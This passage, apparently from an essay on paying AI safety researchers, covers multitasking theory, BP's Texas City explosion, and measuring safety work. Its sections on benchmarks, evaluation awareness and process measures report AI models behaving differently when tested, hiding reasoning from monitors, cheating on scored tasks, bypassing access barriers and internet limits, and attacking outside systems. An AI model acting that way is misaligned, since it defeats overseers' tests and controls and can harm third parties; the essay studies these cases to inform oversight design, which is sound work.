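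Splitting the job has a drawback, though, because people in this example tire faster when they do only one kind of work. With a reward of 1.2, the two specialists would do 1.2 units of capability work and 0.6 of safety work. Two researchers who each did both kinds, on a reward of 0.75, would produce the same totals with 30% less strain. Holmstrom and Milgrom leave out this benefit of variety, which makes their case for specialists stronger.

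Some tasks are also impossible to separate. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that a factory worker paid by the piece may always be able to work faster by giving less attention to detail. A safety team can build a monitoring tool for everybody, but the researcher who designed an experiment is usually best placed to notice that its logs look odd. That researcher may also come to see safety as somebody else's job, and the safety team as an obstacle.

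An employer can also use rules. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain bureaucracy as the restrictions that organisations place on employees when they can't measure performance well. An AI company could forbid researchers to start a test until a colleague has checked the network settings. Researchers then couldn't save time by skipping the check, however large the reward for finishing early. But rules work only for precautions the company can describe in advance.

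The same theory explains when strong rewards are fairly safe. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that fast-food companies typically gave the managers of company-owned restaurants no bonus on sales or profits, while franchisees running almost identical restaurants kept at least 90% of their sales. A franchisee has a stake in the restaurant's future value, which is a reason not to ruin it for a quick gain. Stock gives an AI researcher a similar but much weaker reason.

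### Clocks, alarms and secret inspectors

Early tests of multitasking theory gave mixed results. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) suspected this was because employees in most of those tests knew their employer could see the quality of their work, even if it did not pay for quality. In one well-known study, workers paid piece rates to fit car windscreens had to redo faulty ones at their own expense.

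The economists therefore looked for jobs in which nobody could trace a mistake to the worker who made it. Between 2009 and 2012 they ran nine sessions at five factories in the Chinese province of Fujian. The 126 workers packed clocks, alarms and GPS devices or did simple assembly. Managers knew how much each worker produced, but they inspected no more than 5% of the products and did not record who had made each one. The economists hired inspectors who secretly checked every unit and knew who had made it.

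After a few hours of normal work, a random half of the workers received a letter offering a bonus for each unit above an hourly target. The target was on average 24% above normal output. The other workers received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The two groups then swapped, usually the next day. None of the workers knew they were in an experiment.

Workers produced about 16% more with the bonus than with the encouraging letter, but they also made more mistakes. The average defect rate, meaning the share of all possible mistakes that workers made, was 0.9% during normal work, 1.2% with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus.

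The economists' main estimate is that the bonus raised the defect rate by 72% relative to the letter, although the simple averages differ by only about a third. One reason to be cautious about the larger figure is that it relies on logarithms. Workers made no mistakes in about a quarter of the hours, and zero has no logarithm, so the economists added a tiny number to every defect rate. They report that their choice of number didn't affect the results, but the direction of the effect still seems more trustworthy than its size.

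The bonus affected workers very differently depending on how the factory normally paid them.

| Normal pay | Extra output from the bonus | Change in the defect rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | +29% | +97% |
| Piece rate | +4% | No clear change |

In the published version of the paper, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) likewise find a statistically significant loss of quality only among workers on flat pay. They think workers on piece rates were already producing nearly as much as they could, so the bonus changed little. Piece rates may still have harmed quality. According to the theory, those workers had traded quality for quantity long before the experiment began, much as the researcher in the example has no safety work left to give up once the reward passes 1.2. But the factories had not assigned the two kinds of pay at random, so other differences between the two groups of workers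 could also explain the result.

AI researchers may be closer to the piece-rate workers. Promotion, computing power and credit already favour measurable results, so adding or cancelling a launch bonus might have little effect on how much unmeasured safety work researchers do. If the other rewards are strong enough, a company would have to weaken them a lot before researchers returned to that work.

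The bonus still increased the number of good products, because the extra output exceeded the extra defects. A clock manufacturer can accept those defects, since a faulty clock costs it roughly the price of a clock. In a test of AI agents, one missed warning could cause harm far greater than the value of the test.

As a cheap precaution, Hong and colleagues also suggest that employers who can't reward a task should at least try to observe it, and perhaps publish what they find. They base this partly on an experiment in which an economics journal paid its referees to meet a deadline. The referees worked faster, and their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were no worse. But their comments to authors, who didn't, became slightly shorter.

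### The injury rate at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit that makes ingredients for petrol when they overfilled a distillation tower. At 1:04 pm the liquid in it was 158 feet deep, but the control system showed 7.9 feet. Relief valves opened, and a geyser of flammable liquid shot out of a stack that had no flare to burn it off. The resulting explosion at 1:20 pm killed 15 people, all in or near office trailers close to the stack, and injured 180.

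People outside the refinery suffered too. The blast damaged houses three-quarters of a mile away, and the authorities ordered 43,000 people to stay indoors, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). The financial losses exceeded $1.5 billion. Managers knew before the restart that the tower's level transmitter, a sight glass and a pressure valve were faulty, but nobody had repaired them.

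Engineers distinguish personal safety, which covers accidents such as slips, falls and vehicle collisions, from process safety, which covers fires, explosions and chemical releases. The two need different precautions, since a handrail that prevents falls won't stop a corroded pipe from leaking. BP focused mainly on the injury rate, which mostly reflects personal safety. The Board concluded that the very low rate at Texas City had given the company a misleading picture of its process safety.

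In July 2004, managers at BP's Texas City refinery told the visiting head of the company's refining business that the site had its "best ever" injury rate. Four months earlier, a furnace pipe had burst and caused $30 million of damage. An inspector had recommended examining that piping in 2003, but nobody did. When workers later found that some of it had worn thin, the refinery restarted the unit without repairing it.

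The injury rate was one of the refinery's "1,000-day goals", which its managers introduced in autumn 2003. Other goals covered economic performance, equipment reliability and the completion of health and safety tasks. In 2004 the managers added a goal of cutting maintenance spending by 25%. They did not add one for completing process safety tasks until early 2005, and had not reported any results for it by the time of the explosion.

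Unlike the employer in Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, BP had plenty of information about the neglected task. In the refinery's 2003 assessment of its own maintenance, the part of the site that later exploded scored below the acceptable minimum on 22 of 24 points. BP's auditors called the refinery's condition poor that same year. The managers could have used this information in the site's main goals, but they chose the injury rate.

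Cost-cutting may have mattered more than the choice of measure. In 1999 BP told its refineries to cut their fixed costs by 25%. The head of one refinery thought this was unsafe and refused to make the full cut, but Texas City came close to 25%. Its capital spending on safe operation and legal compliance fell by 45% in a year. But the two explanations are compatible. Savings appear in a company's accounts almost immediately, while a neglected pipe may hold for years. In the meantime, managers could easily have taken a low injury rate as a sign that the cuts were harmless.

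The U.S. Chemical Safety Board interviewed 370 witnesses and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, so its account of the Texas City explosion is unusually thorough. But it covers only one refinery, and we can't learn from it how many other refineries relied on the same measure without an accident, or how much BP's bonuses, as opposed to its goals and budgets, influenced what people did.

BP also set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine all five of its American refineries. The panel's report, quoted by the journalist Uchenna Izundu, concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety. It also warned that a long period without accidents can make a company complacent, because "people can forget to be afraid" (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007).

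The federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, made a similar mistake. It focused its inspections on sites with high injury rates, which left less attention for rare catastrophes, as CBS News reported from the Board's findings. It did only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, despite a series of fatal accidents there, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. OSHA had no stake in BP's profits, so outside oversight doesn't by itself prevent a distorted measure from drawing attention away from the largest risk.

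### Injuries that nobody reports

A low injury rate may also mean that people have stopped reporting injuries. Suppose each of 40 workers will get $500 if their crew has no recorded injuries this quarter, and on the last day one of them cuts a hand on a dangerous machine. Reporting the cut would cost the crew $20,000, so the worker might well bandage it at home and say nothing. The bonus would have improved the record without preventing an injury, and the company wouldn't learn that the machine was dangerous.

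The BP team that investigated the burst furnace pipe, including the refinery's maintenance manager, concluded that "the incentives used in this workplace may encourage hiding mistakes" and that "bad news is not encouraged". The first statement is only a suspicion, and the team did not estimate how many mistakes people had hidden.

A few months later, the refinery's leader increased punishment for breaking safety rules, to create what he called a "culture of discipline". The policy covered only deliberate violations. But a worker with a cut hand would have had to trust a manager to accept that the mistake was genuine, and so might have had another reason not to report the injury.

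Deaths and large fires are much harder to hide than minor injuries, so comparing them with the reported injury rate gives a rough check on reporting. BP claimed that its Texas City refinery had its best injury rate in a year when three people died in accidents there and a fire caused $30 million of damage. Under-reporting would produce this pattern, but three deaths are too few to prove much. Another possible explanation is that BP did reduce minor injuries while its equipment got worse. James Baker's panel thought the company had made significant progress on personal safety.

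Under-reporting could be more damaging at an AI company, where many of the warnings are near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. A near miss leaves no injury to treat, so it is easier to conceal. When OpenAI's agents knocked out an internal service in early July 2026, security staff opened an incident. If each recorded incident had reduced their team's bonus, they would have had a reason to call the outage a routine fault.

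### Could companies reward fewer leaks instead?

A supporter of safety bonuses could reply that BP chose the wrong measure. Leaks and overdue repairs happen often enough to be counted, and they are much closer to the causes of an explosion than cut hands. Merritt, who chaired the Safety Board, told reporters that the industry needed better measures of the risks to its facilities.

The worked example supports this reply. Suppose the company could measure safety work and paid 0.4 per unit for it, on top of the 0.6 at which the researcher already valued it. With a reward of 1.0 for capability work, the researcher would do 0.67 units of each. Safety work would be five times its previous level, and capability work would fall by less than a third.

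But people can distort a new measure too. Suppose a refinery has 100 overdue repairs, of which 95 are minor and five involve pipes that could burst. Each minor repair takes a day and each pipe takes a month. A manager who gets a bonus for cutting the backlog by 90% will do 90 minor repairs and leave the pipes alone. The company could give dangerous repairs more weight, but someone would have to judge how dangerous each one was, and the people who know the pipes best are likely to be the ones whose bonuses depend on that judgment.

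Managers also need money to act on a better measure. The Texas City managers had a goal for completing health and safety tasks, but the later goal of cutting maintenance spending by 25% made that work harder to pay for. In 2003, BP's auditors had already complained of a "checkbook mentality" at the site, meaning that staff spent the money they had and did not seek more to deal with known risks. A manager in that position might find it easier to postpone a repair deadline than to pay for the repair.

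The Texas City explosion does not show whether rewarding better measures works, because managers had added their process safety goal less than three months earlier. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) connects the explosion with a later fatal fire at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, but that fire does not show that better measures failed, since nobody knows how many other fires they may have prevented.

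A company could start by checking whether sites with fewer leaks and fewer overdue repairs go on to have fewer fires. It should do this before paying anyone to reduce the leak count, because the payment would give staff a reason to record fewer leaks. If it later introduced the bonus, it could send inspectors unannounced to a random sample of sites and compare the leaks they found with the recorded leaks.

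## Can AI safety work be measured well enough to reward?

An oil company can count leaks before it knows whether they predict fires. AI companies have a much shorter history to learn from, and careful research often produces nothing to count. To reward safety work, a company would need a measure that improves within a year or two when a researcher takes more care, and that the researcher can't easily improve without taking more care.

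### Serious incidents are too rare

Suppose a careful research team has a 1% chance of causing a serious incident in any year, and a careless team has a 3% chance. A manager doesn't know which kind a certain team is, and so puts the chance that it is careful at 50%. The team then goes five years without an incident. A careful team would manage that 95.1% of the time (0.99⁵) and a careless one 85.9% of the time (0.97⁵), so the chance that this team is careful is now

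0.951 / (0.951 + 0.859) = 0.525

or about 53%. Five perfect years have taught the manager almost nothing. Each clean year multiplies the odds that the team is careful by 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02. The manager needs odds of 19 to 1 to be 95% sure, which would take about 145 clean years.

A bonus for five years without an incident would do little to change behaviour. Careful teams would collect it 95% of the time and careless teams 86% of the time, so becoming careful would raise a team's chances by about 9 percentage points. If the bonus were $100,000 per person, that improvement would be worth about $9,000 to each member over five years, which is far less than the stock AI companies already give them.

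An actual incident is stronger evidence. If the team has one in its first year, the chance that it is careful falls from 50% to 25%. But if half of all teams are careful, about one in four teams that have an incident within five years will be careful teams that were unlucky. The manager would learn much more from what the team did before the incident than from the incident count.

### Near misses tell more, until they affect pay

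Near misses happen more often, so a manager can use them to tell the two kinds of team apart much sooner. Suppose near misses occur at random, averaging one a year for a careful team and three a year for a careless one. After one year, a manager who again starts at 50% would conclude the following.

| Near misses in the year | Chance that the team is careful |
|---|---|
| 0 | 88% |
| 1 | 71% |
| 2 | 45% |
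| 3 | 21% |

A team with exactly one near miss every year would pass 95% in its fourth year.

This works only if teams report what they see. Suppose the company pays a bonus for low counts, and both teams respond by reporting only one near miss in ten. A year with no reports would then raise the manager's estimate from 50% to just 55%. If the careful team kept reporting everything while the careless team reported one in ten, the careless team would look safer and collect the bonus.

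Paying people for each report has the opposite problem, because they could file trivial ones. A company would do better to leave the number of reports out of pay, or to count events that software records whether or not anybody reports them.

OpenAI has made a count of the second kind, although it measured the behaviour of models, not researchers. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with that model, describes how the company replayed 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to its coding agent. Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, each produced the next step, while another AI model simulated the results of their actions. A monitor graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Severity 4 covers actions that are part of a broader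 harmful plan.

Neither model had any flags at severity 4, so they could not be ranked by their number of worst cases. At severity 3, Astra had 34 flags and Sol had 73. If the two models were equally prone to misbehave, a gap that wide would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand.

Besides luck, the drop in flags may partly reflect a drop in how much misbehaviour the monitor could see. The monitor judged misbehaviour by reading the model's written reasoning, and in OpenAI's other tests Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. OpenAI was fairly confident that it had not significantly rewarded or penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning. But a training team whose pay depended on the number of flags would be tempted to do so, and could end up with a model that misbehaves just as often but writes less about it.

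### Scores that rise with the model

AI companies also score their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks they can rerun on each new model. Many are described as safety benchmarks. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked whether these benchmarks measure anything besides how capable a model is.

They first took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense. They combined each model's scores into a single capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models. This score captured about 71% of the variation between models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relation and −100% means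 the reverse order. A higher score on any of the safety benchmarks means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 33% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists tricks that people wrote to get harmful answers | −31% |
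| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of about 68% with each other, so a safety benchmark with an 80% correlation with capability is hard to distinguish from another capability test. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks had this problem. They used the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety.

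If a company paid researchers a bonus for raising TruthfulQA scores, they could earn it by waiting for the company to train a larger model. Someone paid to reduce sycophancy could do excellent work and still get a worse score, because the more capable models were more sycophantic.

An improvement can be real even when the correlation is high. If larger models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users are better off. But the users would have had that benefit anyway, so the company has no reason to pay a safety researcher for it. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, since a test that measured nothing would also have one.

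The obvious remedy is to hold the model fixed and pay researchers for the difference their method makes to it. Ren and colleagues doubted that people would stick to such a rule. Researchers who study how models cope with corrupted data had proposed measures that controlled for capability, but later work drifted away from them. The study's models are from 2024 or earlier, so individual correlations may have changed since, but researchers still have an incentive to choose flattering comparisons.

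### Models that notice the test

Newer models can often distinguish tests from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model may therefore behave differently in a test than with real users, and pay based on test results would reward the researcher only for its behavior in the test.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish tests from real conversations. Given one of each, the models rated the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model in each company's range did best. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

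Models can spot a test when asked, but they also often think about being tested unprompted. Apollo Research, an outside group that examined GPT-6 Astra for three days, found that the model mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. The rate for GPT-6 Astra rose to 50.6% when it was set to reason for longest. Anthropic looked at the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 as well as its words, and in 43% of audit transcripts found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) noted that the figure for three earlier models was 32% to 36%, and complained that Anthropic had barely estimated whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

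One small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behavior a lot. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, which went from 57% to 53%. The post calls this "very tentative", as the work took a couple of days and the comparison used a single task. However, Knecht and colleagues found in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) that when models say they are being tested, their behavior changes little. Both findings could be right if the effect is new.

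Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. In November 2026 two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, published a study comparing how six models behaved in a test called Respecting Warnings and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The results seemed to depend on what a model guessed the test was for. Models that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings respected them 61.3% of the time. Those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions respected them only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because they took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen cautioned that they had matched tests to real cases only roughly.

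A team can benefit from this without being dishonest. Suppose it tries 20 methods of training a model and keeps the one with the best safety score. If one of the 20 happens to make the model better at recognising the test, the team may well choose that method without knowing why it scored so highly.

### Failures that somebody defined beforehand

A study that Anthropic published in August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, dealt with several of these problems. They set AI agents to work on ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. The agents had to invent training methods that would reduce each failure in a small model. For each benchmark the score was

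(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

so a model that went from 40% to 70% had closed half the gap. Every failure had three to five benchmarks, which Chen and colleagues combined by multiplying the results and taking the root (a geometric mean). A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would average 53% in the ordinary way, but here it scored zero. This discouraged the agents from neglecting whichever benchmark was hardest.

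Chen and colleagues always compared the same model before and after training, so nobody could gain by using a larger one. The agents never saw the test questions. The researchers also kept an additional benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents, rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general ability, and had another AI program check the code for forbidden shortcuts. For all ten failures, the method with the highest score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. When the agents worked on just one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others, which is a good argument against paying anybody for a single score.

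The study also scored ideas from 28 human safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours. Anthropic reported that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while the humans' proposals closed 20%. The comparison favors the agents, because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the humans could not revise theirs. Anthropic found that the agents' best method on deception was only 20% ahead of the best human one.

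Even with these precautions, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, an agent ran the same method again in the hope of a luckier score, and a person with a bonus at stake might well do the same. The multitask problem appeared here too, even though the experiment's designers were watching for it. The models became worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check on general ability missed this because it could reliably catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

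Chen and colleagues paid the humans by the hour, and the agents were not paid. The study therefore shows that this kind of safety work can be scored, but not how people would behave if their pay depended on the score.

A month later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, because of the model's test results. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within what the user had authorised and on telling the user what it had done, as Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which Free Press Journal could not identify in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. But it was less prone to "laziness" when a task became difficult,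 according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, so a company that tested only for persistence would have called it an improvement.

OpenAI already had tests for both failings. One of them, Respecting Warnings, checks whether a model stops at a barrier such as an "access denied" message. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the barrier in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. If this was one of the two tests that GPT-6.1 did badly on, Hsu and Arnesen's later results suggest that the model may have behaved better in real use. OpenAI has not published the threshold that GPT-6.1 failed to meet, so outsiders can't tell whether the company set it before seeing the results. The decision to cancel the launch also came during months of public scrutiny, which may have made it easier.

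In both cases someone had described the failure before the work began, so a score could show whether it had grown or shrunk. The main limit of such scores is that they cover only failures someone has already described. After cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic wrote that its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that has no permitted solution. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI likewise built a test of whether models attack the equipment around a hacking exercise. A bonus based on either company's earlier list of tests would not have rewarded anyone for preventing those incidents.

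### Recording precautions

A process measure records whether somebody took a precaution, whatever happened afterwards, so a company can use it without the long wait for an accident. Mint reported that an OpenAI model in training got round its internet limits on 20 September 2026. The monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. A company can measure that kind of delay in every such incident.

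Real alarms may be too rare to judge a team by, but a company could run unannounced drills with false alarms. Suppose careful teams respond within half an hour to 90% of these drills and careless teams to 60%. A team that responded in time to 18 out of 20 would be about 99% likely to be careful. A manager could learn this within months, whereas learning it from the number of serious incidents would take more than a century.

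Staff could still respond quickly without understanding the alarm, or make the monitor less sensitive so that it went off less often. The first problem is fairly minor, since it mostly wastes computing time. The second is dangerous, so the people whose response times the company measures should not control the monitor's settings. A process measure also can't show that a precaution is useless. A researcher may score 100% for confirming before every test that the agents have no route to the internet, even though the check doesn't cover the route they will use.

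### Asking people to judge

Reviewers can consider things that no one thought to measure, such as whether a researcher took a strange result seriously. They can also decline to give a verdict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator refused to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. Apollo Research found low rates of misbehaviour in GPT-6 Astra but warned that they were not substantial evidence either way, whereas a bonus formula would have produced a payment from the same rates.

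Outside testers may also try something that the company didn't. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-6 Astra never attacked the planted equipment. The UK government's AI Security Institute put the model in a simulated hacking exercise where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The institute noted that the model often suspected it was in a simulation, so it may behave differently when the targets are real.

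Judgement has its own weaknesses. Reviewers who want the company to invite them back have a reason to be lenient, and colleagues may trade favourable reviews. Standards can also shift without anyone noticing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complained that Anthropic gathers a lot of data on whether a model has crossed one of its risk thresholds and then decides by "vibes". He thought most of the decisions were good, including the one on biological weapons, but wanted to know what result would have changed that one. He disagreed with Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, because METR had just estimated that AI was making such research at the company about 1.9 times as fast.

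Reviewers could write down beforehand what they would count as a failure, as Mowshowitz wanted Anthropic to do. They could also judge a sample of experiments from the plans and logs alone, before learning the results, so that a lucky result didn't lead them to rate a careless plan highly. If two reviewers working separately often disagreed, the company would know not to base much pay on either opinion.

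### What a company could put a target on

Targets, like monitoring, work well for routine precautions that can be recorded, including responses to drills. They also work for reducing a failure that someone else has already defined, provided the company compares the same model before and after the work and keeps some of its tests secret. Even then, the rewards should probably be small, because 2.4% of attempts in the Anthropic study involved cheating even with no money at stake.

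Some safety work can be assessed only by judgement, such as deciding whether an experiment is too dangerous to run, designing a realistic test, or noticing a kind of failure that nobody has described. No manager could have set a target in early 2026 for discovering that agents would organise an attack over an improvised message board. But if a researcher had worked out in May what the message board meant, reviewers could have recognised the value of that afterwards, and the company could have rewarded it. Managers could then have set other researchers a target for reducing the problem.

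Neither approach works for some safety work. In December 2026 OpenAI wrote that it wants its models to behave as intended "across far more situations than we can ever test". A researcher may spend three years on a method for controlling models that don't exist yet, or on a theory of why a disaster might happen. There is no result to score, and expert reviewers may disagree for years with no way to tell who is right. Paying for the reviewers' approval would mostly teach researchers to agree with them. For this work, the fixed sum that Holmstrom and Milgrom recommended for the builder seems best, in the form of a salary and a guaranteed share of the computing power, with no bonus.

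## Can pay depend on harm that comes late or never?

A plain salary suits safety work that nobody will ever be able to evaluate. But some careless decisions are eventually discovered, and an employer can hold back part of the pay for the work until it has waited to see whether any are. Regulators pushed banks to pay their staff this way after the financial crisis of 2007–08, because a bad loan can look like a good one for years.

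An employer can defer pay, which means awarding a sum now, paying it later, and cancelling it if harm appears in the meantime. It can also pay first and take the money back if harm appears afterwards, which is called clawback. Suppose an AI company awards a researcher $900,000 for work in 2027, in three payments of $300,000 at the end of 2028, 2029 and 2030. In mid-2030 it finds that the researcher had secretly switched off a safeguard in 2027. It can cancel the last payment, but it needs a clawback clause, and perhaps a court, to recover the first two, since the researcher may have spent the money or paid tax on it. Deferral is easier to enforce, but it makes every researcher wait, including those who did nothing wrong.

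### How much would a researcher have to lose?

Suppose a precaution costs a researcher $10,000 in delayed work and lowers the chance of a serious incident by 1 percentage point. If the researcher would forfeit an amount F after an incident, the precaution saves them 0.01 × F on average. They have a financial reason to take it only if

0.01 × F ≥ $10,000

so F must be at least $1 million. Delay raises the figure. If the harm shows after five years, and the researcher treats $1.10 next year as worth $1 today (a discount rate of 10%), F must be 1.1⁵ times as large, or about $1.6 million. If the precaution also lowers the chance by only 0.1 points, F is about $16 million.

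An average year's stock at OpenAI is worth $1.5 million. That would cover the $1 million and most of the $1.6 million, but covering $16 million would take more than ten years of stock.

The company could rely on the same $1 million for every experiment until an incident used it up. The money gives the researcher a reason to take every precaution that offers at least this much safety for its cost.

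Careful researchers would also sometimes lose the money through bad luck, so they would probably ask for more pay to make up for the risk.

Nobody can forfeit more than they have, so the penalty stops growing once the harm is large. A researcher with $3 million at stake can lose at most $3 million, whether the harm is a break-in at another company or a pandemic. If an experiment killed everyone, there would be no penalty, because nobody would be left to cancel the pay or use it.

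Deferred pay may even influence the most worried researchers least. Someone who sees a 30% chance that AI will make money worthless within five years, whatever they do, would need about $2.3 million at stake, instead of $1.6 million, to have the same incentive.

### Stopping pay after a loss

*Large Risks, Limited Liability, and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, 2010) works out the best contract for preventing rare, large losses when nobody can see how careful the employee is. One of its motivating cases is the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery.

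In the model, a manager runs a project that earns a steady profit but occasionally suffers a large loss. Taking care makes losses rarer but never rules them out, and the manager benefits privately from slacking. The manager starts with no money, so the employer can take away only promised future pay. The manager is also more impatient than the employer. The "employer" can be anyone who bears the losses, including society at large.

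The manager's expected future pay must fall after each loss by at least

size of the project × benefit from slacking ÷ increase in the chance of a loss from slacking

which is the rule behind the $1 million figure. Biais and colleagues found that the employer should punish by this minimum and no more, because a harsher penalty leaves the manager with less to lose next time. The manager gets paid only after a long enough run without losses. A loss stops the pay and puts the manager back on probation.

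The minimum penalty can leave a researcher with too little at stake to motivate care afterwards. If a researcher has $1.5 million at stake, and a full-size project requires a stake of $1 million to motivate care, the penalty for one incident leaves only $500,000. Biais and colleagues propose shrinking the project, in this case by half. A half-size project requires half the stake, so $500,000 is enough. The employer lets the project grow again only after the researcher has built up a good record.

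An AI company could copy this without spending more on pay by cutting a team's computing power or its permissions for dangerous tests after an incident. Researchers would feel the loss because they want computing power for its own sake. But in the model, a project half the size does half the damage. A small experiment with AI agents might do as much damage as a large one, in which case shrinking it would protect outsiders much less.

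### How long should the company wait?

Biais and colleagues assume that everybody sees a loss as soon as it happens. *Only Time Will Tell* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) studies work whose consequences show only gradually. An earlier version (Inderst and Opp, 2019) mentions researchers as an example, because patents and citations usually arrive long after the work.

In their model, the employee makes one hidden decision at the start, whether to take care, and evidence about that decision then accumulates. Waiting never leaves the employer with less evidence, but it makes pay more expensive because the employee is more impatient than the employer. If the employee doesn't mind risk, the best contract pays only for the record that points most strongly to care, such as one with no incidents, and it pays on at most two dates. When all the pay comes on one date and the employer is free to choose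 the amount, the employer should wait until the evidence is growing no faster, in percentage terms, than the cost of the employee's impatience.

The table applies this to the $10,000 precaution, which lowers the eventual chance of an incident by 1 percentage point. It uses invented figures for the share of harms that have appeared by each date. The researcher discounts at 10% a year and the company at 5%.

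| Payment date | Harms that have shown | Pay the researcher must stand to lose | The same sum in today's money, to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% | $11.0 million | $10.5 million |
| 3 years | 50% | $2.7 million | $2.3 million |
| 5 years | 80% | $2.0 million | $1.6 million |
| 7 years | 95% | $2.1 million | $1.5 million |
| 10 years | 100% | $2.6 million | $1.6 million |

Paying after one year is too early, because nine in ten of the careless researchers who will cause an incident would be paid before it happened. Paying after seven years costs the company least, because waiting longer would tell it little more and it would still have to compensate the researcher for the delay.

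The best date comes sooner when the employee has good offers elsewhere. If competition already forces the company to give this researcher pay worth $3 million today, it can make all of that pay depend on harm. It then has to wait only until a third of the harms have appeared, which in the table happens between the first and third years. This is encouraging for AI companies because they already pay their researchers a great deal.

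Inderst and Opp found that when an employee dislikes risk or needs a regular income, the employer should spread the rewards over more dates and outcomes, and require a better record for the same payment as time goes on.

All of this assumes the company knows roughly how long harms take to come to light. A bank can estimate that from thousands of old loans. An AI company has few past incidents, and the delay could change with each new kind of model.

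### What happened when loan officers had to wait 90 days

In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015) tested penalties and delayed pay on 206 loan officers from Indian banks, who had a median of ten years' experience. The officers reviewed real applications for small business loans. A lender had already processed these applications, so the economists knew which borrowers had repaid, but the officers did not. Each session had six applications: four from borrowers who had repaid, one from a borrower who had defaulted, and one that the lender had turned down.

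The economists randomly assigned the pay scheme for each session. The main three paid these amounts per file, in rupees:

| Scheme | Approve, and the borrower repays | Approve, and the borrower defaults | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak incentives | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Strong incentives | 50 | −100 | 0 |
| Pay for volume | 20 | 20 | 0 |

An officer who cared only about money would approve a loan if the chance of repayment was above one half under weak incentives, or above two thirds under strong ones. If paid for volume, the officer would approve every loan without reading the file. The real officers still turned down 16% of files under that scheme, so they evidently also cared about something else, perhaps their reputation.

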